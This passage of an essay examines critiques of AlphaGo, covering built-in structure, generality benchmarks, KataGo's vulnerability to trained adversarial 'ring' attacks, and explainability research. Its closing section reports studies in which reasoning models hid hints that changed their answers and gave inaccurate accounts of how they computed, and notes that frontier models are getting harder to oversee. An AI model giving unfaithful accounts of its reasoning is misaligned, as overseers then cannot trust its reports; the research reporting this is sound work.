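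The approach could master chess, as Loukides and Lorica had expected. But DeepMind used this general method to train a separate network for each of three games, and each network could play only its own game. The chess network, like AlphaGo, could not play shogi. Nothing it had learned helped with shogi either, even though the games are related, because shogi training started from random weights.

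### How much the programmers built in

DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had started *tabula rasa*, as blank slates. Marcus disputed this in his January 2018 paper. He treated cognition as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. DeepMind's programs were built with tree search, convolution, the layout of the board and the full rules of the game. The programmers also knew Go well, and Fan Hui, AlphaGo's opponent in 2015, co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper.

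Marcus's best comparison was with DeepMind's own Atari program of 2015. It learned video games from the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick movements, without being given the rules or using tree search. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried this program on Go and failed, though he had no direct evidence. If it could not learn Go, AlphaGo's extra structure explained part of AlphaGo's success, and that success was evidence for "building in the right stuff to begin with".

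Marcus concluded from this that engineers who find a small set of built-in machinery that works for one kind of task can expect it to work for similar tasks, but less well as the tasks become less similar. AlphaZero's machinery might be enough for two-player games with no chance or hidden information, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it might not be enough for poker, or for Diplomacy, in which players have to form alliances. He expected different kinds of task to need their own machinery, such as operations on sentence structure for language and an understanding of other people's minds for forming coalitions.

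Yann LeCun had argued the opposite in a debate with Marcus at New York University in October 2017. Marcus proposed ten things that an AI system should have from the start, including representations of objects, a notion of causality and an ability to weigh costs against benefits. When pressed by the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, LeCun said that none of the ten needed to be innate. Marcus also addressed a weaker reply, that evolution is a kind of learning and so everything innate is ultimately learned. He said this defines learning so broadly that even rock formations would count as a product of it.

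Marcus was right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, and "given the rules" understates how much it was given. But built-in structure limits a method's breadth only if it is specific to the task, and most of AlphaZero's was not. The tree search and the network design were the same for all three games. The use of rotated boards was specific to Go, and AlphaZero still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero without it. The remaining task-specific parts were the rules and the encoding, which an engineer had to write for each game, and MuZero later learned to plan without the rules.

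The larger prediction has been less accurate, and at least on language, LeCun was closer to the truth. Today's language models are neural networks trained to predict text, and they learned grammar without any components designed for sentence structure. Their transformer design is built in, but engineers use much the same design for text, computer code and images.

### One network for many tasks

In May 2022 DeepMind published a system that was broad in the way AlphaZero was not. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks. With the same weights, it could play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind converted words, pixels, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints into sequences of tokens, the small units that language models work with, and trained the network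 to predict what came next. The network used the context to determine whether the next token should be a word or a movement.

Gato learned from recorded examples, not by trying things out or playing against itself. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) describes this training as supervised and offline, and gives Gato's size as 1.2 billion weights. For the games and simulated robots, many of the recordings came from specialist programs that had learned by trial and error, so narrow systems supplied much of the training data for a broad one.

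Gato resembled the half-competent generalist of the toy case. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of its tasks, but it was a poor conversationalist. Learning many tasks together also helped less than researchers had hoped. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework", though Gato's developers expected larger models to gain more. Gato's breadth was also limited to tasks it had trained on, so its results left open how such a system would handle new ones.

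Later general-purpose models are much broader and much better, and Etzioni's phrase "narrow savants" no longer describes the field's leading systems. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model writes software, fills in tax forms, operates a computer through its screen and scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

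### Games that nobody has seen before

A long list of skills would still not satisfy Chollet, who would ask how much data the system needed to acquire them. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which his foundation released in March 2026, is meant to measure the other half of his definition, the ability to learn something new. It consists of 135 small video games that the foundation's own studio designed to be unlike existing games and unlike one another. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions. The player is not told the rules or the goal, and has to find out by acting what the objects do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels that build on one another.

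The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely only on ideas such as that objects persist and can collide. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two completed every level. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private for testing.

To score each level, the foundation divides the human baseline number of actions by the number the AI took and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10/100)² = 1% on that level. Later levels count more than early ones, and the test ends a level if the AI uses more than five times the human number of actions. So an AI cannot practise a game millions of times, as AlphaZero did, but has to learn from about as much play as a person gets.

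At release, the best models scored less than 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4% and GPT 5.4 at 0.2%. Eight months later, the results had reversed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
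| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the September ones from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported November's standard scores in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" and "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Fable at 97.7%. Fable's figure, which must come from a more helpful setup than the standard one, suggests that OpenAI's models are not the only ones that can score nearly 100%.

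In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the adapted one it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when the game gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it had these two features.

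The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapted figure seems a fairer measure of what a model can do, because these features contain no hints about the games, and people taking the test did not have to forget their reasoning after every move. This does not apply to instructions that outside researchers write with particular games in mind. In the foundation's early trials, a setup of that kind raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another.

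In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the human baseline, which is the median among people who completed the level. The foundation had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or some $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

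It is uncertain how much of the rise from under 1% reflects better learning. The visual format may have caused some of the early failure. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% in March, cleared every level of five text games imitating the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games, although it did not have to match human efficiency. Developers may also have trained later models on large numbers of similar games. The foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 used the correct number codes for the colours in ARC puzzles, although nobody had given it the codes. The private games make this kind of preparation harder for ARC-AGI-3, but not impossible.

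An agent built on an openly available model shows that such learning does not depend on a leading laboratory's secrets. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that the agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, using a single graphics card and no internet access. The agent tries a few actions, guesses a rule, and records in its files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so the agent learns each game through these notes rather than by changing its weights over millions of rounds of self-play, as AlphaZero did.

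Chollet's ratio divides by experience, though, so the result depends on what counts as experience. If only actions in the new game count, GPT-6 Astra is more efficient than the typical person who finished the game. If the text and practice problems from its training also count, it had far more experience than any human. Chollet's argument about bought skill was that money spent on one task does not improve performance on others, which is much less true of a model whose training helps it play games it has never seen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects to the test itself, arguing that this approach risks measuring aptitude at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

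ARC Prize accepts much of this. It calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is a general AI, because the games always respond in the same way and have fixed goals, unlike most situations outside a computer. Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed, calling the system impressive and saying that the key unknown was how robust its abilities were. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated because Astra had written itself compact symbolic descriptions of each game. These descriptions support his view that symbols are useful more than his view on innateness, because Astra devised the notation while playing.

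A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not make a model good at Go. Most people finish the benchmark's games within minutes, while Go professionals train from childhood. In chess, OpenAI's o3 was far weaker than AlphaZero, even though it was a far broader system. In August 2025 o3 won a chess tournament for general-purpose models held by Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that runs programming competitions, taking the final 4–0. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, put its strength at about 1,200 Elo, the level of a casual club player. Models have improved enormously since then, so the rating is no guide to how well they play now.

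### Where the breadth came from

General-purpose models came from language modelling, not from running AlphaGo's method on more and more games. *ARC-AGI-3* traces them to the transformer of 2017 and to years of training ever larger networks on ever more text. According to the paper, this training alone produced models that still did poorly on unfamiliar puzzles. Performance improved with models that reason step by step before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3 in late 2024. Gato belongs to the same line, since Reed and colleagues say progress in language modelling inspired it.

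Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. The system tries different actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI lists this method, along with pre-training and alignment, among the sources of Astra's abilities. The training stages also follow the same order. The 2016 version of AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then improved through rewards for winning, much as a modern language model first learns to predict human writing and then improves through rewards for good answers.

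AlphaGo Zero became stronger without human examples, but general-purpose models have not been able to do without them. Go's rules let a program generate as much experience as it needs, but no set of rules would let a machine generate everything people know how to do. Human writing supplied that knowledge instead, and it is the main reason these models can do so many different things. Lanier's remark about software that lives off the efforts of millions of people describes them better than it describes AlphaGo.

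Sceptics who said in 2016 that AlphaGo's training method would not lead to general intelligence by itself were therefore right, and AlphaZero's success at several board games did not change that. But "it can only play Go" was a poor argument for their view, because it was true only of the finished program. It was an even worse guide to what neural networks in general would do. Six years after the Seoul match, a single network could play Atari games and stack blocks, and its design was based on programs that predict text.

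## What "superhuman" play meant

AlphaGo's critics and admirers agreed that the program was superhuman at Go, but the word covers several standards. Average-case superhuman play means beating the best people in most ordinary games. Worst-case superhuman play means playing that well against every opponent, including one that has studied the program for weaknesses. Perfect play means never turning a won position into a lost one. A program that beats every professional alive can still fall short of the last two standards.

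Most of the evidence comes from KataGo, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo. KataGo is an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019. It follows AlphaZero's design and adds some built-in Go knowledge and many improvements that reduce the computation needed for training. Amateurs and professionals use it to study.

### Ordinary matches

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated KataGo's strength from its results against other programs, one of which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. When KataGo played the move its network preferred, without any search, its Elo rating was about 2,740, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits (passes down the search tree) per move, its rating was about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top-ranked human, which implies that KataGo would win about 98% of their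 games. The estimate assumes that a program which beats strong players will also beat weaker ones, but the same team found an exception.

A more direct test came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Go Magic's course *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that these conditions were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance, because people can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms.

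이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, reported that Shin resigned the first game against KataGo after 245 moves. Shin won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5 to take the match 2–1. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits the comeback to a strategy of avoiding fights and securing territory. KataGo still gained ground in both of the games it lost. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts Shin's lead at the start of the third game at 18.5 points, so KataGo had recovered about seven points by the end. These gains may overstate the difference in skill, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety.

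Some headlines left out the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. The article began by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. After the second game, 천 (2026) had described the result more carefully in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* as the first win over KataGo in an official game, though with a two-stone handicap. The match shows roughly how large a handicap the best human now needs against KataGo, which supports the claim that KataGo is superhuman on average.

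### Perfect play

Nobody knows what perfect play looks like on a full 19 by 19 board, so it is impossible to say how far KataGo is from it in general, except in some endgames. Late in a game, most of the board belongs securely to one side or the other, leaving only small, separate battles. A program called an exact solver can work out the value of each battle and combine those values to find the best move, even with more than 60 moves left.

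*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025), from the University of Alberta, compared KataGo with such a solver. It began with 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a single mistake loses the game. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of the puzzles without search and in 74% with 100 visits. More searching helped at first, then made the results worse. In one puzzle with only one winning move, KataGo never rated any move's chances above 40%, and after 25,600 visits it was spending nearly all its search on a losing move. In another, it found a winning move with a small search but switched to a losing one when it searched further.

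The researchers then had KataGo play easier endgames against the solver from theoretically won positions. With 500 visits a move, it kept the win in 90.8% of them. Husna and Müller cite a similar case in the board game awari, where two top programs had seemed almost perfect until a complete analysis of the game showed that they chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

KataGo's errors show that more computing time does not reliably correct a mistaken evaluation. They do not show that people would do better, because Husna and Müller compared KataGo with a solver, not with professionals, and the original puzzles were difficult, with half a point deciding the result.

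### An opponent trained to find weaknesses

The attack by Wang and colleagues revealed a much more serious weakness.

 

The team trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Its network was much smaller than KataGo's and started with random weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained program would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little, so the team started it against early, weak versions. Each time it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later to one that searched more.

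The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass, ending the game, while stray enemy stones in KataGo's territory kept that territory from counting. On average, KataGo predicted a win by about 134 points in these games but lost by about 86. The team then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

Training a new attacker against the repaired program exposed a flaw in KataGo's play itself. The attacker sets up a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, as a human player would. Instead it plays elsewhere, often estimating its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

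| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Searching further helps KataGo, but searching ten million visits per move takes more than an hour a move on a powerful home computer. The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker is a poor player that loses to ordinary amateurs. Results in Go can therefore be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors.

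Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Shin, playing ordinary Go, had needed to receive two stones. Other players have since used the ring attack against several other leading Go programs.

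### Attempts to repair the flaw

Wu responded by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games from ring positions, beginning in December 2022. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits a move. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Convolution relies on small local patterns, which was a plausible reason why KataGo failed to recognise a large ring. The transformer program won two of three games against professionals.

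| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 78% | 467% |

All three defended programs lost to new versions of the ring attack. The transformer program had only a short training run and its attacker used far more computing, so its loss is less damning than it looks, but it does suggest that convolution is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that practises only against itself faces an opponent that has the same blind spot and may never exploit it.

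The defences made attacks harder. One fresh attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the defences also weakened the nine-round program, which lost 66% of its games to the original, undefended KataGo. Training on ring positions did not prevent a different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits.

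Tseng's team also proposed a standard called human robustness. A system meets it if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would consistently do substantially better. None of the defended programs met it, because an amateur can stop these attacks virtually every time. Another group's ResTNet, a network that combines convolution with a transformer, resisted ring positions better but was still vulnerable. These tests did not include the version of KataGo that Shin played in 2026.

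### What the flaws imply about AlphaGo

Nobody has published a test of the ring attack on AlphaGo. The nearest evidence comes from a separate attack on a copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that this attack won 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. AlphaGo probably had comparable weaknesses, but the specific ones may have differed because the version that beat Lee Sedol had also learned from human games and used rollouts.

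Programs like AlphaGo have gaps in competence even within Go. This gives the sceptics a better argument than the one they made, which was that AlphaGo's skill did not extend beyond the game. KataGo, a program of the same kind, can beat any professional in an even game but can misjudge a danger that a novice can learn to see. More than a year of training on such positions had not fully taught it the general idea.

 

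The match victories were still real, because Lee and Ke Jie lost to strong play under the normal rules. The ring attack does not help anyone trying to beat KataGo by ordinary means. People had used KataGo for about three years before anyone published the flaw, and finding it took about a million games against a frozen copy and the equivalent of six years of computing on one graphics processor.

A system with a flaw of this kind can still do harm. An opponent can exploit the flaw only after someone has found it, and until then the system is as capable as its ordinary results suggest. The flaw can also itself be dangerous. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in self-driving cars or automated trading could have dire consequences, and KataGo's estimates gave almost no warning before it lost.

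## "It cannot explain itself": reasons, inspection and understanding

AlphaGo's critics complained from early 2016 that programs of this kind cannot explain themselves. KataGo, for example, could put its chance of winning above 99% one move before it lost a whole ring of stones, and there was no way to ask it why. The complaint can mean that the program cannot state a reason for a move, that people cannot find the reason by examining its internal workings, or that there is no reason to find because the move means nothing to the program. These complaints are independent. A pocket calculator cannot state why 7 × 8 is 56, but an engineer can trace every step through its circuits. A Go professional can talk about a single move for an hour, even though a brain scan would not show where the move came from.

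### The complaints of 2016 and 2017

In January 2016, Nature published an editorial alongside DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper, and the American magazine Reason quoted it at length. The editors described AlphaGo's play as intuitive and wrote that "a human can hardly check its working" before acting on its decisions. When a conventional computer tells an engineer where to place a rivet on an aircraft wing, the engineer can go through the program's assumptions and calculations, which the editors believed is why other people are happy to fly. They argued that a machine like AlphaGo instead becomes an "oracle", and its users need faith as well as trust.

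The editorial also called AlphaGo's moves "invariably correct". Two months later the program lost a game to Lee Sedol. Checking a machine's advice matters because some of it is wrong and the user cannot tell which. If the machine were always right, people would lose little by taking its advice on faith.

Michael Tyka, a Google researcher, raised the same worry from a scientist's point of view. He told Nature, in a remark quoted in Quartz's *The game is amazing. Crazy. Beautiful*, that the knowledge "gets baked into the network, rather than into us".

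In October 2017, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, the REINS research project at Utrecht University published a blog post titled *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* The Guardian had reported that the program derived thousands of years of human knowledge in three days. The post replied that any such knowledge was "entirely implicit", while people can discuss what they know about Go, write it down and argue over it. Besides this complaint about stated reasons, the post made one about inspection, that nobody could get the knowledge out of the machine except by playing against it. Researchers have since tested that claim on AlphaGo's successor.

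### What Go players can put into words

Human experts cannot always state their reasons either. Hassabis wrote in January 2016 that people play Go "primarily through intuition and feel". According to Zientzia.eus' *Solving the dark paths of intuition*, experts generally agree on whether a move was good but cannot explain why they think so. This is largely why nobody could write a scoring formula for Go by hand. If professionals could have stated their reasons in full, programmers could have turned them into code, as they did with much chess knowledge. Michael Nielsen wrote in Quanta Magazine in March 2016 that AlphaGo's developers had found a way of "bottling something very like that intuitive sense".

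Commentators even counted inexplicable play as a strength in a human. The London Review of Books (2016) described Lee's winning move in the fourth game as "a moment of apparently inexplicable intuition".

Still, human players can explain their moves in words, which AlphaGo could not. They call a group of stones "heavy" or "light", and they speak of *aji*, the trouble that a seemingly dead stone may still cause later. This vocabulary lets a professional tell a pupil what a move is for, discuss what would have happened after a different reply, and give up a plan when someone refutes it. These explanations leave a lot out, but they are good enough to teach with. The complaint that AlphaGo could not state its reasons was therefore correct, though the lack of reasons did not make it play worse.

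The 1-in-10,000 figure for move 37 is the policy network's estimate of how likely a person was to play it, and it does not measure whether the move is good. A beginner's blunder might get a similar figure, and Lee's brilliant 78th move did. People sometimes treat the figure as insight into AlphaGo's reasoning. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, wrote that the program recognised that no expert would make the move and "was able to override that recognition". It also quoted DeepMind's David Silver, who credited the program's "own process of introspection and analysis".

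The forecast only made AlphaGo's search slower to try the move. AlphaGo chose the move because the lines that followed scored well, not because it had considered the forecast and rejected it, and it never examined itself in the process.

The record of this search is the nearest thing to a reason in AlphaGo. Suppose the estimates for the lines after one move averaged 0.60 and those after another averaged 0.55. An engineer could then explain the choice of the first move by pointing to the two averages and the replies that AlphaGo had searched. A Go player would next ask why those positions are worth 0.60. The record doesn't explain that, because the estimates come from the value network and rollouts. Any further explanation of the network's estimate has to come from inside the network.

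### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked inside AlphaZero's network for ideas that chess players would recognise. The team came from DeepMind and Google and included the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik. They chose AlphaZero because it had never seen a human game, so it could not have learned any human concepts in its network by imitation.

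They used a method called probing. When the network processes a chess position, each of its 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. For this purpose a concept is anything that a program can calculate from the board, such as whether a player has both bishops or how safe the king is. The team calculated each concept for up to 100,000 positions from human games. For numerical concepts, they then fitted a formula to the activations of one layer at a time:

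predicted concept = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the activations, and the fitting procedure sets the weights (the w's) and b. It also penalises large weights, so the probe uses only a small fraction of the activations. The probe has to be this simple because a more complicated formula might compute the concept itself, which would reveal nothing about AlphaZero. As controls, the team fitted probes to the raw board and to random targets.

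They scored the probes on 30,000 new positions:

r² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. One of the hardest concepts was the overall score that the chess program Stockfish 8 gives a position, which combines material, king safety, mobility and much else. After ten layers, the probe for this concept scored above 0.75. The probe had failed early in training, and most of the improvement came between 16,000 and 128,000 training steps out of a million. AlphaZero had therefore learned to compute information that could not just be read off the board.

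The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately in later layers than in earlier ones. This suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead before the tree search begins. In twelve of the most extreme errors on the Stockfish score, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all twelve positions White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search will deal with it, but AlphaZero's network seems to take the capture into account.

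McGrath and colleagues discuss the limits of probing at length. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard or impossible to recover. A successful probe shows only a correlation, so the network may instead encode a feature that usually accompanies the concept, or it may encode the concept without using it. Probes can also find only concepts that researchers have already defined, so they could not reveal anything AlphaZero had learned that people did not already know.

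### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for that kind of knowledge. They began with the search record, which contains the line of play that AlphaZero preferred as well as lines that it explored and rated lower. They then looked for a list of weights, v, for which at every step

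v · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations on the inferior line)

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The team chose the list with the smallest total weight among those that satisfied the condition, to keep the concept simple. Such a v picks out something that AlphaZero's plan increases, and reversing the inequality picks out something that the plan prevents, without anyone having to name either first.

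The team kept only concepts that contained information from AlphaZero's games that was absent from human games. Each concept also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system that did not know it had to improve at similar positions after studying examples. The team then turned the concepts into chess puzzles for four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. The players solved a first set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for that set, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores appear in the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The puzzle counts in the table are inferred from the percentages.

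| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging but not strong evidence. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle, the second set may have been easier, and the experiment had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The journal version is a little more cautious than the preprint, saying that the results "suggest" an improvement where the preprint says "show".

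One of the puzzles illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The detour draws Black's pawn forward to h6, which weakens the defences around the king. In one line that follows, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on h7. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

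The grandmasters did not learn every concept. One concept involved gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the teaching missed AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on old habits.

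These results contradict the Utrecht post's claim that playing against the machine is the only way to access its knowledge. They fit the post's distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge better. The researchers found it hard to put the concepts into words without oversimplifying them, so the grandmasters learned from examples. The grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's knowledge without anyone stating it as a principle.

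### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the output changes. They did this with Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, to study ladders, the long capturing chases that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn. A ladder works for the attacker unless one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, is in its path. A human player checks for a ladder breaker by following the path across the board.

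The researchers made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. They then ran the network on a board without a breaker and overwrote some of its activations with those from the matching board that had one. The probability should stay near 40% if the overwritten activations play no part in the network's response to the breaker, and fall to about 3% if they account for all of it.

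The network has 40 layers of 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. Overwriting a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full effect on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a fall from about 40% to about 6%. The next most influential channel produced 15.7%. The network's assessment of these ladders therefore depends mostly on the 1,805 numbers that make up channel 118 in those five layers.

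This partly answers the complaint about inspection, and does so better than a probe can, because it shows cause and effect. It is still far from what Nature's engineer could do with the rivet program. The researchers traced 154 components that help to produce the signal in channel 118, but these accounted for only about 40% of its effect. They studied simple ladders running in one direction and left out the tree search. Inspection also did not uncover the ring flaw in KataGo.

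### Whether the moves meant anything

Jean-Christophe Baillie, the founder of the software company Novaquark, made a different complaint in *Why AlphaGo Is Not AI* (2016), a guest post for IEEE Spectrum. He agreed that AlphaGo and similar systems had solved hard problems, but argued that they would not lead to general AI because they attach no meaning to anything. His argument, which Synced's *Why AlphaGo is not AI* (2017) summarises, runs roughly as follows:

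1. A general AI has to make sense of the world for itself and develop its own meaning for what it encounters.
2. Symbols cannot get their meaning only from other symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated this in 1990 with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, who goes from one meaningless string of characters to the next without ever finding out what any of them refers to.
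3. A system therefore needs a body that connects its symbols to things. It also has to develop shared meanings with others, and needs motives of its own, such as curiosity.
4. Deep learning deals only with an earlier problem, how to organise the information coming in. The designer supplies the meaning.
5. AlphaGo's approach is therefore not enough for general AI.

The dictionary example does not fit AlphaGo very well. A Go stone does not stand for anything outside the game, and a position matters because of what can happen next. AlphaGo's value network learned from how games ended, so its numbers were tied to events in Go, the only domain it dealt with. Baillie's point about the designer is stronger, since DeepMind supplied the rules and the aim of winning.

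Language models are a better test of the argument, because learning from text is rather like learning from Harnad's dictionary. They gained a very wide range of abilities that way, without robot bodies. Baillie could reply that the people who wrote the text had bodies, so the models' meanings came from people who had already connected them to the world, and that many models now also learn from images. That may well be right, but he had written that programs whose designers supply the meaning end up with "a narrow domain of expertise". Either today's models have enough meaning of their own, in which case a body was not necessary, or a system can be broad without such meaning. In both cases, little remains of the case that general AI requires robotics, although whether language models understand anything is still disputed.

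### When the machine does give reasons

Language models can give fluent explanations of their answers when asked, but it is uncertain whether these explanations are *faithful*, meaning that they describe the computation that produced the answers.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

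Another Anthropic team compared a model's explanation with its activations in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two together gave 95. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that description from people's explanations of addition, and had learned to add in some other way.

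AlphaGo gave no reasons for its moves, so it could not give misleading ones. Language models do explain their answers, and those explanations may not reflect how the answers were produced, but the reasons human experts give after the event can have the same fault. A model's explanations can still be useful. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing down intermediate steps, those steps are part of the computation and a reader can check them. These results are for models from 2025, however, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

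### Why silence is poor comfort

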